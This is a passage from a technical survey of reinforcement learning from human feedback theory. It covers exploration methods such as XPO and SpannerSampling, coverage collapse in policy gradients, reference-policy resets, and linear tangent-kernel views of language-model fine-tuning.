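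*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner that always samples from its current best estimate has a total shortfall over T rounds that grows only like log T. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which keeps every candidate optimal policy within a bounded probability ratio of the reference policy. That bound can be as large as exp(R_max/β), which for R_max = 1 is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10^43 at β = 0.01. Slow growth in T is therefore compatible with a very long wait for the first good response, despite the apparent conflict with the previous result. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same kind of objective without an extra coverage assumption, but explores through optimism, acting on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that the data allow.

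Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds optimism to online DPO. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. It then minimises

DPO loss + α Σ_i log π_θ(ỹ_i|x_i),

where α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. In the reference-weighted class, lowering log π_θ(ỹ|x) means raising log Z_θ(x) relative to θ·φ(x,ỹ)/β. If θ were the true reward parameter, β log Z_θ(x) would be the highest achievable regularised reward on prompt x. The added term therefore favours parameters that promise a large gain over the reference policy's usual responses. If the promise is true, the policy earns the gain. Otherwise, new labels contradict it.

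Suppose a common response has a reference probability of 0.999, a rare one has 0.001, and β = 0.1. If the learner assumes that their rewards are equal, it samples the rare response once in 1,000 attempts. If it assumes that the rare response's reward is higher by 1, it samples that response 96% of the time, so it soon finds out whether the assumption is right.

Foster and colleagues report that XPO needs about d²/ε² reward queries in the linear class for a shortfall of ε, regardless of the reference policy's coverage. Their queries return a noisy reward for a response, but they note that the main algorithms extend to comparisons. XPO is difficult to optimise because the normaliser enters the added term as −log Z_θ, which is concave in θ. The objective is therefore no longer convex, and Xie and colleagues gave no efficient way to minimise it.

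They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO scored 29.4% and DPO without the extra term scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. They caution that a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so gains of about two points are weak evidence for the exploration term.

### Why finding good responses takes computation

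Foster and colleagues count reward queries and draws from a policy separately. In their framework, the learner knows a response's features only after drawing it. They prove that the number of draws any learner needs grows with the smaller of C_ratio and exp(R_max/β), even if the learner can sample from every policy in the class.

The exact theorem sets R_max = 1 and considers learners that query fewer than one eighth as many rewards as there are responses. In the worst case, they need at least order

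min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_ratio}

draws. With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, each of the first two terms is about 22,000.

In the proof, only one response is good, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy in the class is likely to produce it only if θ points almost exactly in the direction of θ*. In high dimensions, a guessed θ almost never does, so the learner must either try exponentially many directions or keep drawing from the reference policy until the response appears. Optimism can reduce the number of labels needed, but the learner must still do this search.

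SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, does the searching at inference time, by drawing many responses from the reference policy and querying rewards for only a few. Its first phase builds a small set of pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter. For each new pair, it computes

Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ, where M = λI + the sum of ΔφΔφᵀ over the pairs kept so far,

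with λ here a small positive constant. It queries the rewards only if this number exceeds a threshold. Every pair it keeps multiplies the determinant of M by at least a fixed factor above 1, and the determinant can't grow that fast for long, so the number of kept pairs stays limited however many the algorithm draws. Looking through more responses costs computation but not more labels.

The second phase alternates between fitting θ by least squares and sampling from the fitted policy. It samples by rejection from the reference policy, which could be very slow if an error in θ gave some unfamiliar response a huge reward. SpannerSampling prevents this by treating the estimated gap as zero whenever the feature difference lies outside the directions covered in the first phase. Each accepted response then takes about C_ratio draws, up to logarithmic factors.

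The number of reward queries is about

(R_max²/β) × d²/min{ε, β},

independent of coverage. For ε below β this is of order 1/(βε) instead of XPO's 1/ε². The number of draws is about C_ratio (R_max/β)² times the square of the number of reward queries. This matches the lower bound in its dependence on C_ratio but is otherwise expensive. With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the algorithm needs 10,000 reward queries and C_ratio × 10^10 draws. The search also continues after training, because the final policy still needs about C_ratio draws from the reference policy for every response it returns.

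### Why exploration within the class is not enough

XPO and online DPO query rewards only for responses sampled from policies in the linear softmax class. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can both use a modest amount of data and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may include an extra factor as large as exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve certain logic problems.

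The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the feature map. Each response except one stands for a clause, and the remaining response has all-zero features and gives no information about the reward. Every policy in the class gives this empty response almost all the probability unless θ encodes an assignment that satisfies many of the clauses, and finding such an assignment is computationally hard. The reference policy also belongs to the class, so a learner that queries the reward of every response it draws would use nearly all its queries on the empty response. SpannerSampling discards such responses before querying the reward. If the conjecture is true, the same theorem implies that no efficient implementation of XPO works for all linear softmax problems.

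This is a worst-case result about a specially built feature map. It does not show that a bonus in the training loss will fail on the features of a real language model.

Foster and colleagues also show that exploring token by token can reduce computation. If the optimal policy belongs to the token-level class, an algorithm that works backwards from the last token needs a number of draws polynomial in the largest probability ratio for a single token, which can be far smaller than C_ratio. But a linear reward does not guarantee that the optimal policy belongs to this class, and the algorithm's other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

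### Feature-based exploration in language models

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar measure of novelty on real models. Each response has a feature vector h, which is the average of the model's last-layer hidden states over the response's tokens, compressed to 512 dimensions. The response gets a bonus of hᵀM⁻¹h, where M is the sum of the outer products of earlier feature vectors, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The bonus is large for responses unlike the earlier ones.

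In the first set of tests, the model generated a pool of answers to each question, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the one with the largest bonus. A verifier then checked the selected answers. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% over random selection on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and the number puzzle Game of 24. The benefit was largest on hard questions and for strong models. Weak models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, showed no improvement or got worse, which suggests that the method depends on the quality of the features. The method also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, perhaps because incoherent answers also look novel.

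The largest gain was for protein sequences. Random selection took an average of 240 sequences to find a plausible one, and the bonus reduced this to 6.7. Plausibility was based on two computer-predicted quality scores, not laboratory results.

These tests support the idea behind SpannerSampling's first phase, that a pretrained model's features can identify responses worth checking. They do not test its guarantee, because the tested algorithm never fitted a linear reward and diverse answers can be useful whether or not the reward is linear in h. The algorithm also reduced the verification needed but not the computation, since the model had to generate the whole pool first. A variant that steered generation without a pool solved more of the hardest mathematics questions only when it could make more than about 500 to 640 attempts per question.

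Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and measured how often at least one of k sampled answers was correct. Compared with the original model, ordinary GRPO raised this rate for small k but lowered it for large k, because the answers became less varied. Adding the bonus prevented this drop. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 answers from the model trained with the bonus were as likely to include a correct one as 256 from the model trained with ordinary GRPO. A competing method that rewards unlikely correct answers did slightly better on AIME until k reached 64.

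This second experiment departs further from the theory. Exploration comes from the training objective, and responses are sampled from the policy itself. Foster and colleagues prove that this kind of method cannot always be efficient, so its success here suggests that these mathematics problems are easier than the worst case. The features also change as the network trains, but are fixed in the linear theory. In the language-model tests, an automatic check scored each answer as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the same bonus would help with human preferences, where a novel response might exploit errors in a learned reward.

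## Training by gradient ascent on reward

The policy stage of two-stage RLHF is reinforcement learning. The learner samples responses, scores them, and moves θ a little in the direction that raises expected reward. For a linear softmax policy, this is harder than fitting text or preferences because expected reward is not concave in θ, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the policy rarely gives good responses. Training can also make the best response less likely while the average reward goes up.

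### Why expected reward is not concave

In the plain form, the log-probability of a fixed response is

log π_θ(y|x) = θ·φ(x,y) − log N_θ(x).

The log-probability log π_θ(y|x) is a term linear in θ minus the convex function log N_θ(x), so it is concave in θ. Training on example text minimises the average of −log π_θ(y|x), which is therefore convex. The DPO loss for whole responses is also convex, so every local minimum of either loss is a global minimum.

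Expected reward is an average of probabilities, not of log-probabilities. For one prompt with a good response (reward 1, feature 1) and a bad one (reward 0, feature 0), the expected reward equals the good response's probability, σ(θ). This is an S-shaped curve, convex below θ = 0 and concave above it, with slope σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). At θ = −10, the probability and the slope are both about 0.000045. Training on the good response as example text instead maximizes its log-probability, whose slope at the same point is 1 − σ(θ), or almost 1. Starting there with a learning rate of 1, raising the good response's probability to one half takes about 11 steps on log-probability and about 22,000 on expected reward.

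### The policy gradient

The gradient of log π_θ(y|x) is φ(x,y) − φ̄(x), where φ̄(x) is the average feature vector under the current policy. For one prompt, the gradient of expected reward is therefore

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y) (φ(x,y) − φ̄(x)) = Cov(φ, r),

the covariance between features and reward among the policy's own responses. With several prompts, it is the average of these covariances. A feature gains weight if the responses that have more of it earn more reward. Gradient ascent with this formula is called REINFORCE, and PPO and GRPO build on it.

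If a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, and the policy is correct with probability p, the covariance equals

p(1 − p) × (average features of correct responses − average features of incorrect ones).

When p is one in a million, the gradient is about a millionth of the difference in features. If a learner estimates the gradient from samples, the basic estimate is exactly zero for any batch without a correct response.

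With a linear reward and a KL penalty, the gradient has another useful form. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* writes it as

∇J = β Σ_θ (θ_opt − θ), with θ_opt = θ_ref + θ*/β,

where Σ_θ is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy. This gradient is zero only at the optimal policy. If Σ_θ(θ_opt − θ) = 0, then (θ_opt − θ)·φ has the same value for every response to the prompt, so θ and θ_opt define the same policy. Training therefore has no false optimum to stop at, but it can enter regions where Σ_θ is so small that θ hardly moves.

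### Natural policy gradient

Sham Kakade proposed the older remedy, the natural policy gradient, in 2001. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is Σ_θ for a linear softmax policy. With a linear reward and no penalty, the ordinary gradient is Σ_θθ*, so the natural gradient is θ*. Each step adds a multiple of θ* to the parameters, however rare the good responses are. In the example with two responses, ten steps of size 1 raise the good response's probability to one half. The learner still has to estimate the matrix and the gradient, and can't do so for features it never samples.

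Agarwal and colleagues proved that in the tabular class, the convergence rate of the natural gradient does not depend on the number of states or actions. For linear softmax policies, they proved that the shortfall in reward after T steps is of order 1/√T, plus errors that more steps can't remove. The main one is the compatible function approximation error, an idea that goes back to Sutton and colleagues. For a single response per prompt, it is the smallest value over w of

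E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x) − w·(φ(x,y) − φ̄(x)))²],

where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. The minimising w is the natural gradient. The error is zero if the reward is linear in the features. In the example with short, medium and long answers, with length as the only feature and a reward of 1 for the medium answer, the best w under the uniform policy is 0 and the error is 2/9. The natural gradient then leaves the policy where it is, two thirds of a reward unit below the maximum.

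A learner that fits w to samples also incurs an estimation error. The fit uses the current policy's data, so it may be poor in situations that a better policy would reach. Theorists call the resulting error the transfer error. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), which studies reinforcement learning with constraints, assumes bounds on both errors. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses natural gradient steps for linear softmax policies and treats the error in a linear value estimate as an added bias.

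Later work improved the rate to linear convergence, where each step shrinks the shortfall by a constant factor. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proved this for an objective that rewards randomness, under conditions on the features and on how much the relevant distributions differ. Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, removed the need for the randomness bonus by increasing the step size geometrically. The case of a linear reward r and one response per prompt shows why this works. After steps of total size s, the policy is proportional to π_0 exp(s r), where π_0 is the starting policy, and its shortfall is at most a constant divided by s. If each step is twice as large as the last, each one roughly doubles s and so halves the bound.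 With sampled data, Alfano and Rebeschini's guarantee holds up to a term that depends on the approximation error, the estimation error and the condition number of the feature covariance matrix, which is large when some directions vary much less than others.

Nika and colleagues apply a similar rescaling to the policy stage of two-stage RLHF and prove that the shortfall in the regularised objective shrinks like e^(−t)/β over t steps. Their proof assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to the prompts in the data are linearly independent. The policy therefore needs at least as many features as there are such responses, which makes the policy class as flexible as the tabular one on those prompts. No practical feature map has the 10^470 dimensions this could require, although Nika and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive because a developer can choose other features.

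### Coverage collapse

Language model developers start from a pretrained model that already gives good responses fairly often, and they would like the amount of training needed to depend on how often it does so. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, published in November 2026, points out that most earlier guarantees for policy gradients don't have this form. Many assume a uniform starting policy or depend on the lowest probability the best action has at any time during training.

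The paper measures a policy by its response coverage, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of giving an optimal response. This is the expected number of draws needed to see one, so lower is better. Write C_base for the starting policy's value. The paper then constructs a problem in which C_base is 6 and REINFORCE is still extremely slow. The policy class is tabular, and there is one prompt with these responses, for a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64:

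| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| best | 1 | 1/6 |
| runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| about 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

In the tabular class without a penalty, the gradient for a response's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In units of the learning rate, the first step with ε = 0.01 raises the best response's score by 0.085 and the runner-up's by 0.16. The runner-up's score rises more only because that response starts out twice as likely. Each bad response's score falls by only about 0.002 because each is rare.

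The policy therefore moves away from the bad responses mainly by raising the runner-up's score, which also takes probability from the best response. The best response starts out one third as likely as the bad responses combined, and during this phase it never becomes much more than four times as likely as they are. So it nearly disappears along with them, even though expected reward rises at every step.

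Once the runner-up dominates, the average reward is close to 1 − 3ε. The best response's advantage is then only about 3ε, and the gradient multiplies this by its tiny probability. For a learning rate α of at most 0.2, the theorem says that reaching a shortfall of ε and staying there takes at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

steps, even with exact gradients and with any KL penalty to the starting policy. At α = 0.2 this is about one step for ε = 0.01, 680 for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. By contrast, 26 draws from the starting policy include the best response more than 99% of the time.

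The delay reduces reward only slightly in this construction. A policy that always gives the runner-up falls short of the optimum by 3ε, so at ε = 0.0001 the learner's reward rises from about 0.9997 to 0.9999 over those 57 billion steps. The theorem proves that good initial coverage does not guarantee fast convergence, but it does not show that developers should expect large losses from collapse.

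A simulation in the paper uses a wider gap. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and 100 bad responses share the remaining probability. With exact gradients and a fixed reference, REINFORCE went through a long plateau and first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

### Why the penalty to the starting policy does not help

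A KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy, but a strong penalty keeps the final policy too close to the initial one to reach near-maximal reward. In the construction, the regularised optimum gives the best response ½ exp(3ε/β) times the probability of the runner-up. The policy gets within ε of the maximum reward only if this ratio is at least 2, so the penalty coefficient β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε.

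With such a small β, the penalty for losing the best response is low. A policy that drops it and keeps the other responses in their original proportions has a KL divergence of log(6/5), or about 0.18, from the starting policy, so the penalty is at most 0.4ε.

The penalty pulls harder as the best response becomes rarer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its decline. The gradient multiplies this pull by the response's probability, which falls much faster than the logarithm grows. In terms of the formula βΣ_θ(θ_opt − θ), the distance from θ to θ_opt never increases during training, but progress stalls because the best response's contribution to the covariance Σ_θ becomes exponentially small.

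Online DPO with a fixed reference has the same weakness if it uses a squared loss and takes gradient steps on new samples, because its gradient is then proportional to that of the KL-regularised objective.

### Resetting the reference

The paper's remedy is to replace the reference with the latest policy at regular intervals. Its general scheme, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats two steps:

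- Set the reference to the current policy π_t. With penalty β, the new target is proportional to π_t exp(r/β).
- Train until the next policy π_{t+1} is close to this target.

Each round can use a large β because the policy only has to improve a little. As with REBEL, t rounds that reach their targets exactly give a policy proportional to π_base exp(t r/β), where π_base is the starting policy. The probability of an optimal response then never falls, and the shortfall in reward is at most β log(C_base)/t. With a linear reward, the target has parameter θ_t + θ*/β, which is one natural gradient step of size 1/β. Resets therefore lead to the same policies as the natural gradient, but the learner can reach them with ordinary gradient steps, without inverting a matrix.

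Ordinary steps work well within a round because the target is close. For a linear softmax policy, the paper proves that the remaining shortfall in the round's objective is at most

½ × (largest ratio of target to current probability) × ∇J·(θ_opt − θ).

A small gradient therefore implies a small shortfall when the ratio is moderate. The ratio stays moderate if β is large, but can grow exponentially in 1/β if β is small.

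The paper bounds the shortfall in reward after T steps of exact gradient ascent on a single prompt. Let D be the largest distance between two feature vectors times the length of θ*, so that no reward gap exceeds D. With β = D, the shortfall is at most 2.7D/T. With β = D/10, the bound is about 450,000 times larger. Ten exact rounds at β = D have the same final target as one run at β = D/10, so resets replace one hard problem with ten easy ones. In the simulation, resetting every 100 steps with β = 1.28 brought the reward to 0.99 after 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps did so after 520.

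Real training only approximates each target, and errors can build up over the rounds. The paper's central theorem covers any sequence of policies with positive probabilities, however the learner obtained them. If in each of T rounds the KL divergence from the new policy to its target is at most

1 / (64 C_base T² log(eT)),

the final shortfall is at most β log(2C_base)/T. Every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting policy did, on most prompts. "Most" means at least 79% of prompts for 100 rounds and 84% for 10,000. The tolerance is strict. With C_base = 6 and 100 rounds, it is about 0.00000005, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a particular training method will meet it.

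Resets also weaken the safeguard that the KL penalty provides in RLHF, because t exact rounds are equivalent to a fixed penalty of β/t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. The theory measures success by a reward that the learner observes directly, so it doesn't account for the harm from exploiting errors in a reward model.

### The bound for PPO without clipping

The paper analyses a simplified PPO to show that a practical kind of algorithm can meet the tolerance. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the current policy for each prompt in a batch, then takes many gradient steps on that batch. It weights each response by π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) to correct for the change in the policy since sampling. Standard PPO clips these weights to limit their effect, but this version, PPO-NoClip, relies on the KL penalty alone.

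For a linear softmax policy with a reward that is linear in the same features, PPO-NoClip comes within ε of the maximum reward after a number of gradient steps of order

C_base B³/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors. Here C_base is the response coverage of the starting policy, ε is the allowed shortfall, and B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of θ*. No reward exceeds B in size, and the algorithm sets β = B. It needs about B/ε rounds, and the theorem's tolerance is then of order ε²/(C_base B²). The number of steps per round is inversely proportional to the tolerance, and multiplying the two gives the bound. The number of sampled responses is larger by a factor of about d.

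The polynomial upper bound for PPO-NoClip is smaller than the exponential lower bound for REINFORCE when ε is small enough, but not at every useful accuracy. In the collapse example, where B is about 1.4, ε must be less than about 0.00006, with unspecified constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored. At larger values of ε, the simulation is better evidence for resets than the comparison of bounds is.

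Linearity matters in two places. A linear reward ensures that the policy class contains the target of every round, and linear features let the KL penalty keep probability ratios bounded during the inner steps. The results differ in how much of this they need:

| Result | Policies | Reward | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage collapse | tabular | the constructed example | exact gradients |
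| reset theorem | any sequence with positive probabilities | any bounded reward | each round close to its target |
| PPO-NoClip | linear softmax | linear in the same features | sampled gradients |
| PPO with clipping | a finite class containing every target | any bounded reward | assumes each round is solved accurately |

The result in the last row bounds only the number of samples. Clipping helps in that setting by limiting the influence of very large weights, but it adds nothing in the linear case because the penalty already keeps the weights small.

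The paper proves similar step bounds for methods that fit log-ratios to rewards by squared error. In an on-policy version of REBEL, both responses in each pair come from the latest policy. The loss is then a convex quadratic in θ, and minimising it exactly gives the natural gradient step. The method Moonshot used for its Kimi models compares each response's log-ratio with its reward minus the average reward. This loss is also convex for linear softmax policies, but its minimiser is slightly biased because the average reward is not the correct normaliser. A larger β reduces this bias but requires more rounds, and the step bound becomes C_base^(5/4) (B/ε)^(7/2).

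### Log-ratios after a reset

Resetting the reference policy changes how log-ratios relate to reward. After one exact round, β times the log-ratio of the new policy to that round's reference equals the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio to the starting policy is the sum of the log-ratios from each round, so after T exact rounds, β times the difference between two responses' log-ratios is T times the difference in their rewards.

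In the example with responses A, B and C and β = 0.5, one round of training changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.781, 0.105 and 0.115. A second round, with the reference reset to the first round's policy, gives 0.922, 0.028 and 0.050. Measured against the first round's policy, the new log-ratios of A and C are 0.167 and −0.833, and multiplying their difference by β gives the true reward gap of 0.5. Measured against the starting policy, they are 0.612 and −1.388, and the same calculation gives 1.0. Someone who has only the starting and final policies, and doesn't know how many resets there were, can recover the reward gaps only up to a common positive factor.

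The reward may also change between rounds. DeepSeekMath, for example, resets the reference policy when it retrains the reward model. Even if each round is solved exactly, the log-ratio against the starting policy then reflects the sum of the successive rewards and need not be proportional to any one of them.

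## When a neural policy behaves like a linear one

The log-probabilities of a neural policy are nearly linear in its weights for small changes, though not in general. Preference training starts at the reference policy, so if the weights don't move far, a linear softmax policy with the network's gradients as features approximates the result. Experiments on language models have also found a different linear structure in how log-probabilities vary across prompts and responses, which predicts some unexpected effects of preference data.

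### Tangent features

Let θ₀ be the weights of the reference policy and w = θ − θ₀ the change that training makes to them. The tangent features of a response are the gradient of its log-probability at the starting weights,

g(x,y) = ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), evaluated at θ = θ₀.

A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ≈ g(x,y)·w.

Gopalan and colleagues base their analysis of DPO on this expansion, which replaces the curved surface of implicit rewards with its tangent plane at the reference policy. This plane is the same for every β.

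Except for the missing normaliser Z, the expansion matches the reference-weighted form, with g as the feature map and βw as the parameter vector. Probabilities sum to one, so g(x,y) averages to zero over the reference policy's responses, and log Z has no first-order term in w. When w is small, log Z is about half the variance of g·w, which is negligible.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same expansion to the DPO loss. The result is logistic regression on differences in tangent features, with zero offsets because training starts at the reference policy.

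This regression has one feature per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, an error bound proportional to √(d/n) is useless at any realistic number of comparisons. But gradient descent on the linear model moves w only along the gradients of responses in the data, so what matters is how those gradients overlap with each other and with the gradients of new responses. The neural tangent kernel measures the overlap:

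k((x,y),(x′,y′)) = g(x,y)·g(x′,y′).

At the start of DPO, a gradient step of size η on one comparison changes the log-probability of any other response by about ηβ/2 times the difference between its kernel value with the chosen response and its kernel value with the rejected one. The linear model treats this kernel as constant, but *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the same inner product to analyse how DPO moves the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, points out that it can change during training.

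### What controls the error

By Taylor's theorem, the linear approximation to the log-ratio has error ½wᵀHw, where w = θ − θ₀ is the step and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability at some point between θ₀ and θ. If the curvature in every direction is at most M in absolute value, the error is at most M‖w‖²/2 in absolute value. Halving the step halves the linear term and roughly quarters the error, so the relative error roughly halves.

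A large β keeps the step small because the implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. To represent a reward gap of R, the log-ratios of two responses have to differ by only R/β. To first order, the shortest weight change that achieves this has length R/(β‖Δg‖), where Δg is the difference between the two responses' tangent features. The resulting error in the implicit reward gap is at most βM‖w‖², or

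MR² / (β‖Δg‖²),

which shrinks like 1/β. Gopalan and colleagues' Proposition 8 is the formal version of this argument, and they conclude that a large enough β brings the error below any tolerance.

A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates the effect. It scores two responses to one prompt, giving the first a score of ab and the second a score of 0. Both weights start at 1. If the true reward gap is 1, training has to raise ab from 1 to 1 + 1/β. Gradient descent keeps the two weights equal, so each ends at √(1 + 1/β).

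| β | Final value of each weight | Required change in log-odds | Change the linear model predicts | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.049 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.828 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 3.317 | 10 | 4.633 | 46% |

The approximation is best when training changes the policy least. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of the better response by only 1.1, while at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000.

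With a finite dataset, β may not limit the step. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that some weight change ranks every training pair correctly, which is plausible when a network has far more weights than there are comparisons. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up this weight change always lowers the loss. The learning rate and length of training determine how far the weights move, and β affects only how quickly the loss flattens as they move.

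A direct penalty on the distance from the starting weights gives firmer control. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study training with a squared loss and a penalty of strength λ/2 on ‖w‖². They prove that after training time t,

‖w‖ ≤ 2LE₀ (1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where L bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights and E₀ is the initial error. Without the penalty, the bound is 2LE₀t. At t = 100, a penalty with λ = 0.1 therefore cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

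They also bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation, but the bound is loose. It grows with training time and stays positive even if the network is exactly linear. A stronger penalty is not always better, since it also stops the model from adapting to the task.

### Training only the last layer

In the output-matrix model, the last hidden vector h does not change during training, so the token scores are exactly linear in the trained weights, however large the training steps are.

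The log-probabilities are still not linear, because each token has a normaliser. If training changes the scores of the possible next tokens by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference policy, the log-normaliser increases by about 0.005 more than the average score does. Over a response of 100 tokens, this adds up to 0.5. As in other token-level models, this nonlinear part need not cancel in the DPO loss, but the remainder is small if the totals for the two responses are similar.

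Training deeper layers adds a second source of error, because h then depends on the weights being trained. The linear model should therefore be most accurate when only the last layer is trained, although this also restricts training the most.

### The kernel account of fine-tuning

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad test of the linear approximation on a pretrained language model. The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Each task had only 16 or 64 training examples per label, with five random samples of each size. In most tests the task was a fill-in-the-blank prompt, and the model answered by choosing between words such as "great" and "terrible".

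The experiments compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which fits a linear model on the tangent features without updating the network. The table shows test accuracy for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and training by stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
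| AG News (news topic) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI (inference) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (question type) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Matching accuracy shows that the tangent features are good enough for the task, but not that the linear approximation describes fine-tuning itself. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion, checked whether it reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and compared the kernel before and after training. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all three tests. On QNLI with 64 examples per label, kernel regression met the 90% standard, but the expansion failed the half-improvement test on all five samples.

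The thresholds were lenient. A linear model that misses almost half the improvement still passes, and so does a kernel whose entries change by an average relative distance of just under 2. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

They attribute most of the failures to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt, for example, was only a colon, which gives the model little indication that it should classify a question. Even on tasks where kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one.

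Their theorem offers a reason. If a very wide pretrained model can already solve the task from the prompt, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output is close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly needs to change the network. DPO does not meet the condition on the derivative. All log-ratios are zero at the start, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap is −β/2 on every pair, however well the model already answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that preference training is close to linear, although a separate argument, such as the one about large β, still could.

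The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Early in training, this is close to using only the gradient's sign, and Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel for that case. The network can still be linear in its weights, but the usual kernel no longer describes how training on one example affects the output on another.

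Later theory weakens some of the assumptions but still does not fully cover real models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully connected pretrained network can be replaced by its linear approximation during fine-tuning, but current language models are transformers, which have a different architecture. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites proofs for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and describes the support for pretrained language models as empirical. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) states its theory for the kernel of the output layer and includes measurements on LLaMA-3-8B. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, which is partly why they propose the distance penalty.

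The kernel view also applies to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. One thin matrix starts random and the other at zero, so the first gradient step uses a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections onto enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning is close to linear, the rank should therefore matter little once it is large enough.

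### Log-probabilities of low rank

The tangent expansion describes what happens when the weights change. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) instead studies how one model's log-probabilities vary with the text. The paper arranges them in matrices with a row for each history (the text so far) and columns for possible continuations. If such a matrix has rank d, each history and each continuation can be given a vector of d numbers so that every entry is the inner product of the two corresponding vectors.

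They built a matrix from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia. Each entry was the model's score for a next token after a history and part of a continuation, and they kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The matrix's singular values show how much each extra dimension improves a low-rank approximation. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open language model.

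The threshold is α = 1/2 because the squared singular values decay like i^(−2α), and their infinite sum is finite only if α > 1/2. Above this threshold, a fixed rank gives the same relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, while below it the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training, and it appears early in pretraining. Golowich and colleagues also show that this structure does not follow from the softmax bottleneck, which limits the rank only for single next tokens.

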